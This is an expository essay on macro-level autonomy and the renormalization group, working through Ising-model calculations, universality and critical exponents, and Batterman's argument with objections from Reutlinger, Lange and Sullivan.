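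Robertson thinks this standard is too strict. Her account, *generalised autonomy*, builds on the philosopher James Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance. She counts a macro-level outcome as autonomous from a micro-level detail if the detail affects the outcome's probability when we know nothing else, but no longer does once we know the right macro-level fact. The detail is then conditionally irrelevant, and the macro-level fact is said to *screen it off*.

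Both conditions hold in the original Markov chain. Over a long run, the system is in M about 71% of the time. If we learn that it is in A, the probability that it will be in M at the next step rises to 80%. Knowing only that it is in M also gives 80%, so M screens off the difference between A and B. In the altered chain, a system in M stays there with a long-run average probability of 58%, but the probability is 80% if it is in A and 40% if it is in B, so M no longer screens off the difference.

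Autonomy of this kind comes in degrees. Robertson's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a simple rule. A small pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid at a quarter of the maximum speed, and its present position is enough to predict its later one. The prediction works until the glider hits debris, and whether it does depends on the exact state of other cells. So the glider's position screens off the rest of the grid only for a limited time and only for most arrangements of the cells.

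Robertson suggests ruling out such exceptions with background conditions, for example that no debris lies in the glider's path. This can make the screening off exact, but someone may have to study the cells to find the right condition. She doesn't think deriving a macro-law from the micro-level threatens the law's autonomy. The derivation may even show how long the micro-details stay irrelevant, and under what conditions.

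Autonomy also belongs to particular facts rather than to whole sciences. Evolutionary biology doesn't need quantum mechanics to explain why European robins migrate, but according to research Robertson cites, explaining how they navigate does require it.

Screening off is too easy if we can choose the macro-variable after seeing the outcome. For example, the macro-state "whatever activations make the network answer yes" screens off every other fact about the activations but doesn't explain the answer. A useful macro-variable needs a description that doesn't mention the outcome, and it should help predict more than one thing.

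### What it means to set an average

A macro-variable that predicts a system's behavior well may be useless for controlling it. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, give the example of mice from two strains, one heavier than the other. Some mutations are common in the lighter strain but have no effect on weight. A summary of the genes chosen only to predict weight would include these mutations because they indicate the strain, but editing them into a mouse would not change its weight.

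Even when the micro-level causes are known, a macro-level intervention can be ambiguous. "Put the system in M" is a clear instruction in the original Markov chain, because A and B lead to the same macro-level future. In the altered chain, the exit probability afterwards can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, depending on how often the experimenter chooses A. Simoes and colleagues therefore define an intervention on a macro-variable to include a probability for each micro-level intervention that would carry it out. In practice they start by treating all micro-level interventions as equally likely, which here gives an exit probability of 0.4. The result is well defined, but it depends on the probabilities chosen.

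The ambiguity can extend to the direction of causation. In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) consider four variables. X₁ causes Y₁ and Y₂ causes X₂, and each effect always equals its cause. The macro-variables are the average of the two Xs and the average of the two Ys.

Suppose Alice can act only on X₁ and Y₁. If she raises X₁ by 2, Y₁ also rises by 2, and both averages rise by 1. If she raises Y₁ instead, only the Y average changes, so she concludes that the X average causes the Y average. Bob can act only on X₂ and Y₂. When he raises Y₂, both averages rise, but when he raises X₂, only the X average does, so he concludes that the Y average causes the X average. Alice and Bob agree about every micro-level cause, and neither has made a mistake. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that the causal direction between the averages depends on which actions are available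 as well as on the system.

They give a more familiar example with the weather. Today's outdoor temperature helps to predict tomorrow's, and in ordinary records it makes little difference whether "temperature" means the temperature of the air around one thermometer or the regional average. The distinction matters a great deal for interventions, because warming the air around the thermometer has almost no effect on tomorrow's reading, while warming the whole region does affect it.

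Causal abstraction avoids this problem by requiring every permitted way of setting a macro-variable to have the same macro-level effect. This requirement is demanding for a neural network because an experimenter can set any activation to any value. She can raise the average of 1,000 activations by 1 by adding 1 to each, or by adding 1,000 to a single one. An average that predicts the output well on ordinary inputs may still predict it after the first change but fail completely after the second, which real inputs might never produce.

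## How does the renormalization group show which details matter?

We can check whether a proposed macro-variable screens off the remaining detail, but the check doesn't explain why so much detail drops out, or why it drops out in very different materials. The renormalization group (RG) explains this for an important class of systems. We remove a little of the finest detail, work out how the rest behaves without it, and repeat. A detail matters at large scale if its effect grows as we repeat the step.

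Leo Kadanoff (2010), in *Theories of Matter*, illustrates the step with a grid of 81 spins, which are tiny magnets that point up (+1) or down (−1). We divide the grid into nine blocks of nine and replace each block with a single spin that points the way most of the spins in it do. We then shrink the picture so that the new spins are as close together as the old ones were. The last part, usually the hard one, is to find the interaction between the new spins that reproduces their behaviour.

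### Removing every second spin from a chain

Every part of the step is exact for the one-dimensional Ising model, a single row of spins in which each spin tends to agree with its two neighbours. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to e raised to the power K × (agreeing neighbour pairs − disagreeing pairs). The coupling K is the interaction strength divided by kT, so a cold chain has a large K.

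*Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (Singh and Singh, 2024) works through a version of the step that removes every second spin. For each group of three neighbouring spins, the calculation adds the contributions from both values of the middle one. If the outer spins agree, the middle spin agrees with both or with neither, and the sum is e²ᴷ + e⁻²ᴷ. If they disagree, the middle spin always agrees with exactly one of them, and the sum is 1 + 1 = 2.

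The outer spins are therefore more likely to agree than disagree, by a factor of (e²ᴷ + e⁻²ᴷ)/2. A direct coupling K′ between them would give a factor of e²ᴷ′. If we set the two factors equal, the result simplifies to

tanh K′ = tanh² K.

In a long chain, tanh K is the average product of two neighbouring spins, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are independent. These averages multiply along the chain. Neighbours in the thinned chain used to be two places apart, so their average product is (tanh K)².

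Starting from K = 1, the coupling falls to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013 over four steps. The remaining neighbours were originally 16 places apart and are practically independent. We have made no approximation, so the surviving spins have exactly the same statistics as they did in the original chain.

The *correlation length* is the distance over which the agreement between spins falls by a factor of e. At K = 1 it is 3.7 spacings. Each step doubles the spacing, so the correlation length halves when measured in the new spacings, as *Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning* (2018) notes. At K = 3 it is about 200 spacings, so the order takes about six more steps to disappear than at K = 1. It disappears at any finite K, because even a very large K falls by about 0.35 per step. The step leaves only K = 0 and K = ∞ unchanged, and these are its *fixed points*. K is infinite only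 at absolute zero, so the chain has no lasting order at any higher temperature.

The same step can erase a difference between two chains. Suppose the couplings along a chain alternate between 1 and 0.5. Each removed spin has one strong link and one weak link, so the rule becomes tanh K′ = tanh 1 × tanh 0.5, and every new coupling is 0.37. A uniform chain with a coupling of 0.68 also gives 0.37, so the two chains are identical after this step.

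### The central limit theorem as renormalization

Details usually fade gradually. In the central limit theorem, for example, we can calculate the rate exactly. The theorem is that sums of many independent random quantities tend towards a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. Jona-Lasinio, in *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*, derives it by repeatedly replacing two independent variables that have the same distribution with (x₁ + x₂)/√2.

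The shape of a distribution can be described by its *cumulants*. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, the third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth measures how heavy its tails are compared with a Gaussian's. All of a Gaussian's cumulants beyond the second are zero. When we add two independent variables with the same distribution, their cumulants add, so each cumulant doubles. Dividing the sum by √2 then divides the k-th cumulant by 2 to the power k/2. Each step therefore multiplies the k-th cumulant by 2 to the power 1 − k/2, the rule given by Ashworth, Liò and Caso (2025) in *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*.

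| Cumulant | Factor per step | Factor after ten steps | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.41 | 32 | relevant |
| Variance | 1 | 1 | marginal |
| Third (skewness) | 0.71 | 1/32 | irrelevant |
| Fourth (tails) | 0.5 | 1/1024 | irrelevant |

A departure from a fixed point is *relevant* if it grows under the step, *irrelevant* if it shrinks and *marginal* if it stays the same. Here, every Gaussian with mean zero is a fixed point, because adding two independent draws from it and dividing by √2 gives the same Gaussian. Changing the variance gives another fixed point, so the variance is marginal.

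For example, we can compare a fair coin that gives +1 or −1 with a dial that is equally likely to stop anywhere between −√3 and √3. Both have mean zero and variance 1, but their fourth cumulants are −2 and −1.2. After ten steps, each new variable combines 1,024 of the originals, and the fourth cumulants are about −0.002 and −0.001. Somebody who measured only the new variables would need very precise data to tell that one set came from coins. More generally, Kadanoff points out that renormalization makes it practically impossible to work out the small-scale interactions from large-scale behaviour.

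A "relevant" quantity in this sense is one that grows under a particular step, which doesn't make it important, and a different rescaling rule changes which quantities grow. If we divide the sum of two variables by 2 instead of √2, the mean stays the same and the variance halves. This is a plain average, and its distribution narrows towards a single value as we repeat the step, which is why the mean kinetic energy of a gas is so steady. *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* (2010) compares the possible factors and finds that dividing by √2 keeps the variance fixed and preserves a Gaussian with finite spread.

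The cumulants evolve separately only because the renormalization step is linear. Ashworth and colleagues trained very small neural networks to carry out this step and showed that a network with symmetric weights and a quadratic activation function cannot do so exactly, because squaring mixes the mean with the variance. The central limit theorem still matters for wide networks, where each neuron sums many signals, but the nonlinearity between layers complicates its use.

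### What happens when the parts are correlated

The theorem also requires the variables to have finite variance and to be independent, or close to it. Jona-Lasinio describes a *critical point* as one where the theorem fails because the parts are too strongly correlated. He illustrates this with a hierarchical model, in which spins form pairs, pairs form pairs of pairs, and so on. The spins can take any value, and without interactions each has a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. At every level, the interaction favours blocks whose spins have the same sign. The parameter b gives the strength of the interaction relative to temperature, and c determines how much of it remains in larger blocks.

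Suppose c is 1.5 and we divide the block's total by √2 at each step. For large blocks, the variance of the rescaled total approaches 1/(1 − 6b), which is 1 if the spins don't interact (b = 0), 2.5 if b is 0.1 and 25 if b is 0.16. In all three cases the total still has a Gaussian distribution. A critical point needs a different rescaling. At b = 1/6 this variance becomes infinite, and we have to divide by 1.63 at each step instead of √2 (about 1.41) to get a sensible limit.

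The new rule changes how quickly other details fade. At the critical point, each step multiplies a fourth-order departure from the Gaussian by 2/c². With c = 1.5 the factor is 0.89, so the departure shrinks slowly and is still irrelevant. With c = 1.3 it is 1.18, so even a small departure grows. It is now relevant, and a Gaussian is no longer the typical outcome. Jona-Lasinio reports that when c is slightly below √2, the block totals approach a different, non-Gaussian fixed point.

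Real materials have critical points too. Below 647 kelvin, liquid water and its vapour can coexist at different densities. These densities get closer as the temperature rises and become equal at the critical point. The difference in density is an *order parameter*, a macro-variable that summarizes the collective state of many components. For a magnet, the order parameter is the net magnetization, which also vanishes at a critical temperature.

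*Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman, 2017) describes a fluid near its critical point as droplets of vapour inside droplets of liquid inside larger droplets of vapour. The forces between molecules are still short-range, but the correlation length becomes very large, and in an infinite system it diverges at the critical point. Renormalization works well here because each step measures the correlation length in units of a larger spacing. A finite, nonzero correlation length shrinks in these units, so at a fixed point it must be either zero or infinite. It is zero at the chain's fixed point, K = 0, and infinite at the fixed point that describes a critical point.

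### From growth rates to critical exponents

The Ising model has a critical point above absolute zero only in two or more dimensions, where the calculation is no longer exact. On a square grid, removing a spin leaves couplings between every pair of its four neighbours and a further interaction among all four at once. The next step produces still more kinds of coupling. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) notes that an early attempt to cut this process short gave results that agreed rather poorly with known exact ones.

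Kenneth Wilson turned Kadanoff's idea into a full theory around 1970. He allowed every possible kind of coupling from the start, so a material is represented by a point in a space with one dimension for each coupling, and each renormalization step moves that point. In practice, physicists have to approximate by keeping only some of the couplings.

A crude approximation due to Alexander Migdal and Kadanoff keeps only one coupling. We delete half the links in the grid, double the strength of the rest to compensate, and then remove spins as we did in the chain. The new coupling is K′ = ½ ln cosh 4K, which has a fixed point at K = 0.305. If we start at 0.30, the coupling falls to 0.25 after five steps and continues towards zero, where the spins are independent. If we start at 0.31, it rises to 0.38 and continues towards infinity, where all the spins agree. The fixed point separates couplings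 that lead to disorder from those that lead to a magnetized state.

*Linearization* means approximating the step, very close to the fixed point, as multiplying the coupling's distance from that point by a constant, here 1.68. This constant determines how the correlation length diverges. If we start half as far from the fixed point, we need another 1.34 steps to reach the same distance as before, and each step doubles the length that one spacing represents. The correlation length is therefore 2 to the power 1.34, or about 2.5, times as large. In general, it is proportional to the starting distance raised to the power −1.34.

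The size of this power, 1.34, is a *critical exponent*, usually written ν. Lars Onsager's exact solution of the two-dimensional Ising model gives ν = 1, so the approximation gets the exponent wrong even though its structure is right. Critical exponents come from growth rates at a fixed point, so they don't depend on details that have faded by the time a system reaches it.

An ordinary magnet's critical point has two relevant departures, one in temperature and one in the external magnetic field. Both must be zero for the system to reach the fixed point, so an experimenter has to adjust two quantities to find a critical point. For a fluid, they are temperature and pressure. All the other departures shrink on their own. The growth rates of the two relevant departures also determine the other standard exponents, including β. The order parameter vanishes in proportion to the distance below the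 critical temperature raised to the power β.

### Materials that share exponents

In 1945, E. A. Guggenheim compared the densities of coexisting liquid and vapour in several fluids. Batterman reproduces Guggenheim's plot of eight fluids, with each density divided by the fluid's critical density and each temperature by its critical temperature. The points for all eight fall on one curve. As Kadanoff recounts, Guggenheim fitted the curve with an exponent β = 1/3. Mean-field theory, the standard theory at the time, treats each part of a system as responding to the average of the others. It predicted β = 1/2 for every material.

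The agreement extends beyond fluids. Batterman quotes a table of β values that Kadanoff published in 1971, shown here next to current theoretical values.

| System | β in the 1971 table | Current theoretical value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field theory | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two-dimensional Ising magnet | 1/8 | 1/8, exact |
| Carbon dioxide and xenon, liquid–vapour | 0.35 | 0.3264 |
| Three-dimensional Ising magnet | 0.315 | 0.3264 |
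| Superfluid helium | 0.359 | belongs to a different class |

The value 0.3264 follows from two other exponents that Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024) calculate to at least seven digits in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*. Their method, the conformal bootstrap, uses consistency conditions that a theory with no characteristic length should satisfy, and doesn't follow the renormalization steps. They obtain 0.62997 for ν, compared with 0.62998 from direct simulation of Ising spins. Close agreement between such different methods is strong evidence for this value of ν.

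Physicists explain the shared exponents by saying that the materials flow to the same fixed point. Systems that do so form a *universality class*, and physicists call their shared behaviour universality. Many of the differences between carbon dioxide, xenon and a magnet are irrelevant at the fixed point. The number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter usually do matter. Systems in the Ising class must have short-range interactions and an order parameter that is a single number.

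Matching exponents are good evidence that two systems share a universality class only if the measurements are precise enough to rule out neighbouring classes. Batterman groups superfluid helium with fluids and three-dimensional magnets because its exponent agrees with theirs within the experimental error of 1971. But its order parameter has two components, and Kadanoff's later review puts helium in a different class from the liquid–vapour transition. Similarly, *Renormalization for Philosophers* (2014) lists nickel's measured β of 0.36 among examples of universality, but nickel's magnetization can point in many directions, whereas an Ising spin has only two.

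Mathematical proof is much further behind. Reehorst's *Region bounds, error margins and certified positivity in the numerical conformal bootstrap* (2026) gives what he describes as the first theorem-grade bounds for the three-dimensional Ising case. They imply that β lies between 0.285 and 0.373, which excludes both 1/2 and 1/8. The theorem applies to every theory that meets its assumptions. Physicists believe exactly one does, but Reehorst points out that this belief rests on universality and is unproved.

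Irrelevant details can still matter for other questions. The critical temperature is 647 kelvin for water and 304 kelvin for carbon dioxide, and renormalization gives no reason to expect these to agree. Even near the critical point, where fluids and magnets have the same leading behaviour, fluids have small corrections that magnets lack. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* attributes these corrections to a difference in symmetry. Reversing every spin and the field leaves a magnet's behaviour unchanged, but a fluid has no exact counterpart of this symmetry. Marginal couplings can also make universality classes less distinct. In Kadanoff's example of two coupled Ising models, the exponents vary continuously with the strength of the coupling.

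Batterman argues that an explanation of universality must do more than list what the materials share, such as their number of dimensions and their symmetry. It must show why those features matter and why critical behaviour stays the same when other microscopic details change. He thinks the renormalization group shows both.

### What the method needs

The renormalization group requires a notion of scale, which orders details from fine to coarse so that we can remove the finest first. This order comes from distance in a magnet and from the number of variables already combined in the central limit theorem. Neural networks have no agreed equivalent.

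Because interactions in the chain were local, removing a spin affected only its two neighbours, and the new chain had the same form as the old one. If every spin interacted with every other, removing one would change the couplings among all the rest. But Kadanoff notes that mean-field theory works well when each particle interacts directly with many others, because the average then closely approximates what each particle experiences. This is a different argument for ignoring detail, and it doesn't require a sequence of scales.

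Without a **rescaling rule**, we can't compare the system before and after a step, and "growing" and "shrinking" have no clear meaning. The rule also has to suit the system. For example, the hierarchical model's critical point required a factor of 1.63 instead of √2. We have some freedom in how we form the blocks. Jona-Lasinio explains that different renormalization steps give the same exponents if a smooth change of variables turns one into the other.

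The growth factors describe small departures from a fixed point and may be badly wrong for large ones. The system must also be large enough to allow the steps needed for details to fade. For independent variables, the fourth cumulant falls to a tenth of its starting value after between three and four steps, when each block contains about ten variables. In the hierarchical model with c = 1.5, the corresponding departure shrinks by only 11% per step at the critical point, so reducing it to a tenth takes about 20 steps, when each block contains roughly a million spins.

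Crowther's *Decoupling emergence and reduction in physics* describes the same requirement in particle physics, where low-energy theories omit processes that appear only at much higher energies. The omitted terms contribute in proportion to a power of the ratio of the low energy to the high energy. If that ratio is 1/100 and the power is two, the error is about one part in 10,000. If the energies are similar, the terms are too large to leave out.

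Meeting all these conditions still doesn't tell us which variables to use. Crowther gives the example of a solid. Its detailed description uses electrons and atomic nuclei, but its low-energy behaviour is often easier to describe with phonons, collective vibrations that don't appear in the detailed description. She writes that in difficult cases, physicists need guidance from outside the theory to find such variables.

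## How does Batterman argue from universality to autonomy?

Jerry Fodor held that psychology is autonomous from physics, but he admitted in 1997 that he could not explain how such autonomy was possible. He found it entirely mysterious how "unimaginably complicated to-ings and fro-ings of bits and pieces" at the micro-level converge on stable macro-level properties. Robert Batterman took up this puzzle, as Reutlinger describes in *Why Is There Universal Macro-Behavior?*.

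The puzzle is harder if psychological states are *multiply realizable*, that is, if different physical states can underlie the same psychological state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might correspond to one type of physical state in a human and another in a Martian or a robot. A law about pain would then hold for systems that have very little in common physically.

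In 2000 Batterman proposed that physicists had already solved this kind of puzzle. He thinks that multiple realizability is the same phenomenon as universality in physics, and that the renormalization group's explanation of universality also shows how a macro-level theory can be autonomous.

### Why this rainbow, and why rainbows in general

Batterman distinguishes two questions. One is why a particular rainbow has the spacings and brightness it has, and the answer may depend on the sizes and shapes of the drops in that shower. The other is why rainbows share a pattern when the drops differ every time. He argues that answering the first question for every rainbow would not answer the second.

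The elementary optics of the rainbow illustrates an answer to the second question. A ray enters a spherical drop of radius R at a distance b from the line through its centre. It bends, reflects once off the back and bends again on its way out. The angle between the returning ray and the incoming sunlight is 4r − 2i, where sin i = b/R, sin r = (sin i)/1.33, and 1.33 is the refractive index of water. As b grows, this angle rises from zero to a maximum of 42° at b = 0.86R and then falls. Near the maximum it hardly changes with b, so a lot of light returns at close to 42° and we see a bright bow.

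The drop's radius R appears only in the ratio b/R. Sunlight falls on the whole face of every drop, so every drop receives rays at all ratios from 0 to 1, and the bow appears at the same angle whatever the radius.

This calculation treats light as rays, which is accurate only in the limit where drops are much larger than the wavelength of light. In *The Devil in the Details* (2002), Batterman calls explanations that depend on such limits *asymptotic*. They explain what different cases have in common by showing that the details that distinguish them drop out in the limit. We can expect exceptions where the limit is a poor approximation. Fog droplets, for example, are too small for the ray calculation to work well, and they produce a broad, almost white bow.

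Some details of the drops still affect the scale of the pattern. Faint extra bows often appear just inside the main one, and halving the diameter of the drops spreads these bows about 1.6 times as far apart. The spacing therefore varies from shower to shower, but the pattern is the same once we allow for this stretching.

### The argument step by step

Batterman developed the argument over several works, and we can set it out in six steps.

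1. Systems with very different micro-details show the same large-scale behaviour.
2. Deriving each system's behaviour from its own micro-details does not explain why the systems agree.
3. To explain the agreement, we have to show that the differing details make no difference to the behaviour, and why the few features that do matter are the ones that matter.
4. For behaviour near a critical point, the renormalization group shows both.
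5. The large-scale behaviour is therefore stable, in that it stays the same under a wide range of changes to the micro-details.
6. A theory that omits those details can therefore predict and explain the behaviour, and to that extent it is autonomous.

*Autonomy of Theories* (Batterman, 2017) covers the last step, with fluid mechanics as its main example. Fluid mechanics predicts the flow of water extremely well by treating it as a continuous substance, although water consists of molecules. A review of Batterman's 2021 book *A Middle Way* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his wider aim as turning the old debate about reduction and emergence into one about autonomy.

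"Stable" has an exact meaning here, which Batterman takes from Leo Kadanoff. Suppose only nearest neighbours interact in an Ising magnet, and we gradually add an interaction between second neighbours. Let λ be the ratio of the second coupling to the first. When λ is zero, the magnetization near the critical point is some function m₀(h, ε), where h is the external field and ε is the relative distance from the critical temperature. Universality implies that for other values of λ the magnetization is

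a × m₀(bh, cε).

The numbers a, b and c and the critical temperature depend on λ, but the function m₀ does not. To predict a particular magnet's behaviour near its critical point, a physicist therefore needs only m₀ and the values of those four numbers for that magnet. The macro-level theory is autonomous from the micro-details only with respect to m₀, since the four numbers still depend on them.

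Some changes do alter the function. Gradually turning an Ising magnet into a Heisenberg magnet, whose spins can point in any direction, leads to a different universality class. So stability holds only for some changes, and the renormalization calculation has to establish which ones.

The argument depends mostly on the demonstration in step 4. Without it, the universality in step 1 is only an observed agreement, which might be a coincidence or might fail for the next material somebody tests. The demonstration also makes the observed agreement almost unnecessary. If xenon were the only fluid in the universe, renormalization would still show that changing the forces between its atoms would leave its exponent the same.

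Haug, in *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details*, makes a similar point about an example from Hilary Putnam. A rigid square peg 15/16 of an inch wide will not go through a round hole one inch across, because the peg's diagonal is 1.33 inches. Putnam connected the irrelevance of the peg's atoms to the fact that pegs of many materials would get stuck in the same way. Haug argues that the atoms would be irrelevant even if only one microscopic structure could make a rigid peg. The explanation uses the shapes, sizes and rigidity of the objects, and it does not use the angles between chemical bonds, whether or not those angles vary from peg to peg.

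Step 2 is more doubtful. To support it, Batterman cites the physicist Michael Fisher, who imagined a computer large enough to solve the quantum equations for a material and return the right exponent. Fisher said that we would still not understand why the exponent depends only on dimension and symmetry. That seems right for a computer that returns only a number. But the rainbow calculation left the radius of a single drop as a variable, R, and showed that the angle does not depend on it. That one derivation from the lower-level theory answered both of Batterman's questions. Step 2 is therefore convincing when applied to separate numerical calculations, but much less convincing when applied to a derivation that tracks which quantities affect the result.

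The argument also has a gap between steps 4 and 6 for fluid mechanics. The calculations that give critical exponents apply near a critical point, and water flowing through a pipe at room temperature is far from one, so the autonomy of ordinary fluid mechanics needs a separate demonstration.

### Minimal models

The lattice gas example in *Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice, 2014) is one place to look for that demonstration. A minimal model is a drastically simplified model that scientists use to explain real systems. In the lattice gas, identical particles move on a triangular grid, each going one place in one of six directions at every time step. When two particles meet head-on, they leave along a different line. Collisions preserve the number of particles and their total momentum.

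Hardly anything about this model resembles water. Yet if we average over many sites, a slow flow between two walls has the same profile as a slow flow of water. It is fastest in the middle, and halfway from there to the wall it moves at three-quarters of the top speed. Batterman and Rice hold that the model explains the flow of water because a further argument shows that the model and real fluids belong to one class, whose members all behave alike at large scales because the details that distinguish them are irrelevant. They deny that it explains the flow because it shares certain features with water.

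An earlier lattice gas, which used a square grid with four directions of motion, shows why that further argument matters. Its particles also interacted only locally, and their collisions conserved particle number and momentum, but the averaged flow depended on the grid's orientation. Six directions provide enough symmetry to reproduce a fluid that behaves the same way in every direction, but four do not. Someone who listed only locality and the two conservation laws as the features shared with water would have wrongly expected the square grid to work.

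Batterman and Rice's second example is from biology. Ronald Fisher (a different Fisher) explained why so many species produce roughly equal numbers of males and females. Suppose a population has 100 males and 300 females, who together produce 600 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the average male has six offspring and the average female has two. A parent who produces sons has three times as many grandchildren per child as one who produces daughters. Natural selection therefore favours sons until the numbers are equal.

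If raising a son takes twice the resources of raising a daughter, the balance shifts to two daughters for each son. A son then has twice as many offspring on average as a daughter, which exactly offsets the extra resources. In both cases parents as a whole invest equally in the two sexes. The argument uses no facts about what the species eats or how long it lives, so on Batterman and Rice's account very different populations can belong to the same class.

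### Are shared features enough?

The main objection is that renormalization explanations are more ordinary than Batterman suggests. Reutlinger argued in 2017 that renormalization explains shared behaviour by finding features that the systems have in common. For example, carbon dioxide and xenon both fill three dimensions, and their order parameters have the same symmetry. In Reutlinger's view, citing these facts explains why their exponents agree.

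Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, makes three objections to Batterman and Rice. One is that their account gives explanations no direction. If the lattice gas explains the flow of water because both belong to the same class, then the flow of water should equally explain the lattice gas, and nobody thinks it does. Another is that their account may reduce to the common-features view, because the argument that puts the two systems in one class cites features they share.

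Lange also questions whether an explanation must show that the features it cites are necessary. We accept that a stone broke a window without first asking why glass is brittle.

Batterman agrees that dimension and symmetry are common features, but replies that we still have to explain why they are the relevant ones. The eight fluids in Guggenheim's plot also all consist of electrically neutral particles. Adding that fact to the list of common features would not improve the explanation, but we learn this from the renormalization calculation, not from the list itself.

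This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a bare list is enough. It is less effective against the suspicion of collapse, because the full explanation still cites shared features and then adds a proof that they are sufficient. A defender of common features can accept that proof as part of the explanation. The objection about direction is much weaker if we want to explain the pattern across the whole class, because the lattice gas and water are then both instances of that pattern and we don't have to use either to explain the other.

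Alexander Franklin objects to Batterman's reliance on Kadanoff's block method. He argues that only the field-theoretic approach, which starts from a formula for the energy in terms of the order parameter, explains universality.

Batterman answers that this starting formula already omits the molecular details. The formula also contains only even powers of the order parameter, so it assumes the symmetry whose importance we wanted to explain. We still have to show that it is the right formula for a real fluid. But the block method needs a similar justification, because its calculations usually start from Ising spins rather than carbon dioxide molecules. Batterman says the block calculations show "in principle" that the details are irrelevant.

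### Is the explanation causal?

Batterman also claimed in his original paper that renormalization explanations are not causal. He reasoned that a causal explanation describes the detailed mechanism behind an event, whereas a renormalization explanation leaves out most of the mechanism by design.

Reutlinger agrees with the conclusion but rejects this reason for it. An economist can give a good causal explanation of a price rise while ignoring most of the buyers' psychology and all of their biology. Reutlinger's own argument is that the renormalization step replaces one mathematical description of a fluid with a coarser description of the same fluid. The first description neither precedes the second in time nor causes it. Since these replacements are a large part of the explanation, he concludes that the explanation is mathematical.

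Reutlinger adds that even causal accounts that allow for missing detail are usually about a single kind of system. They explain, for example, why a certain population of foxes and rabbits grows as it does. It is less clear whether they can explain why two systems with different causal mechanisms behave alike.

In *Universality caused*, Sullivan (2019) replies that abstraction is never an event, so it is irrelevant that neither description comes before the other in time. Her test is whether the coarse description still represents causes. The original description of a magnet represents interactions between its spins, which Reutlinger accepts as causal information, and each renormalized version represents the interactions at a larger scale. She contrasts this with the impossibility of dividing 23 whole strawberries equally among three children, which doesn't depend on the physical make-up of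 strawberries.

Sullivan also thinks an explanation can be causal when it compares several systems. When an aeroplane accelerates for take-off, a helium balloon in the cabin drifts towards the front, and a hydrogen balloon would do the same. Both drift forwards because the air pressure is higher at the back of the cabin and both gases are lighter than air, which is plainly a causal explanation. Sullivan aims only to shift the burden of proof, and she doesn't claim to have shown that renormalization explanations must be causal.

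Sullivan is more convincing about the cited features. An experimenter can change a magnet's exponents by making it into a film so thin that it is effectively two-dimensional, which looks like an ordinary causal intervention. The reason the exponents depend on dimension is mathematical, so the complete explanation seems to contain both causal and mathematical elements. The argument for autonomy does not depend on how we classify the explanation, because the micro-details are irrelevant either way.

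### How far the argument reaches outside physics

To solve Fodor's puzzle on the model of renormalization, we would need a space of possible physical systems that includes humans, Martians and robots, a repeatable step that removes detail from any of them, and a reason to think that the ones capable of pain all flow to the same fixed point. Nobody has anything like this for pain. Batterman's argument therefore shows that stable macro-level laws need not be mysterious, but it doesn't show why psychology has any.

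Even within physics, how far renormalization applies is open to question. It is the usual explanation of why the theories that describe elementary particles belong to a small, mathematically well-behaved group. Ruetsche argues in *A Problem of Scale* that part of the basis for this explanation may be too weak to support it.

Fisher's argument about sex ratios shows that one can demonstrate irrelevance without renormalization. But it assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton considered insects whose offspring mate where they hatch, so that brothers compete mainly with one another. He calculated that if only two mothers lay eggs in one place, about a quarter of the offspring should be sons. This exception isn't apparent from Fisher's arithmetic, so Hamilton had to think of it. By contrast, near a fixed point a physicist can in principle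 sort every small departure within the chosen space of theories into those that grow and those that shrink, including ones nobody had thought to test.

Systems can also be similar for a reason that has little to do with details ceasing to matter at large scales. Sullivan mentions the golden mole and the marsupial mole, which are not closely related but have similar fur and claws and cannot see. Both live underground, and natural selection favoured the same traits. Selection explains only the similarities in the traits it acted on. The two animals reproduce quite differently, since one is a marsupial and the other is not.

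A trained neural network resembles the moles in that training selects weights that give a low loss on the training data. Two networks may agree on that data because training pushed both towards the same answers. Their agreement does not show that the differences between their weights are irrelevant in the physicist's sense, and the networks may disagree on inputs unlike any in the data.

Autonomy in Robertson's sense is easier to establish, since it requires only that a macro-variable screen off the remaining detail. Researchers can test this by holding the macro-variable fixed and changing the detail. If the outcome stays the same, they have evidence of autonomy for the changes they tried. They still lack a reason to expect the same result from other changes, which renormalization provides for magnets.

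## Does the argument need infinite limits, and does it rule out reduction?

The renormalization calculations behind Batterman's argument describe infinitely large systems, but real magnets and kettles of water are finite. Batterman has argued that physicists cannot do without the infinite systems, and that this is an obstacle to reducing the macro-level theory to the micro-level one. Most people in this dispute use "reduction" roughly as the philosopher Ernest Nagel did. One theory reduces to another if we can deduce its laws from the other's, using definitions that link the two vocabularies. The kinetic derivation of the gas law is a reduction in this sense, with temperature defined as mean kinetic energy.

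### Why a finite system has no sharp transition

Thermodynamics represents a phase transition, such as boiling, as a *singularity* in the free energy, a point where the free energy or one of its rates of change has a kink or a jump. In statistical mechanics the free energy is −kT ln Z, where Z is the sum of e^(−E/kT) over all micro-states and E is the energy of each micro-state. Menon and Callender, in *Turn and Face The Strange … Ch-Ch-Changes*, explain why this formula never gives a finite system a singularity. Each term in the sum is a smooth function of temperature, a finite sum of smooth functions is smooth, and so is its logarithm. An infinite sum need not be smooth, and Onsager derived a sharp transition in 1944 by working in the *thermodynamic limit*, in which the number of particles and the volume grow without bound while the density stays fixed.

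Renormalization has the same difficulty. The fixed point that describes a critical point has an infinite correlation length, but correlations cannot extend beyond the sample. If we keep replacing blocks of spins with single spins in a finite magnet, eventually too few spins are left to group into blocks.

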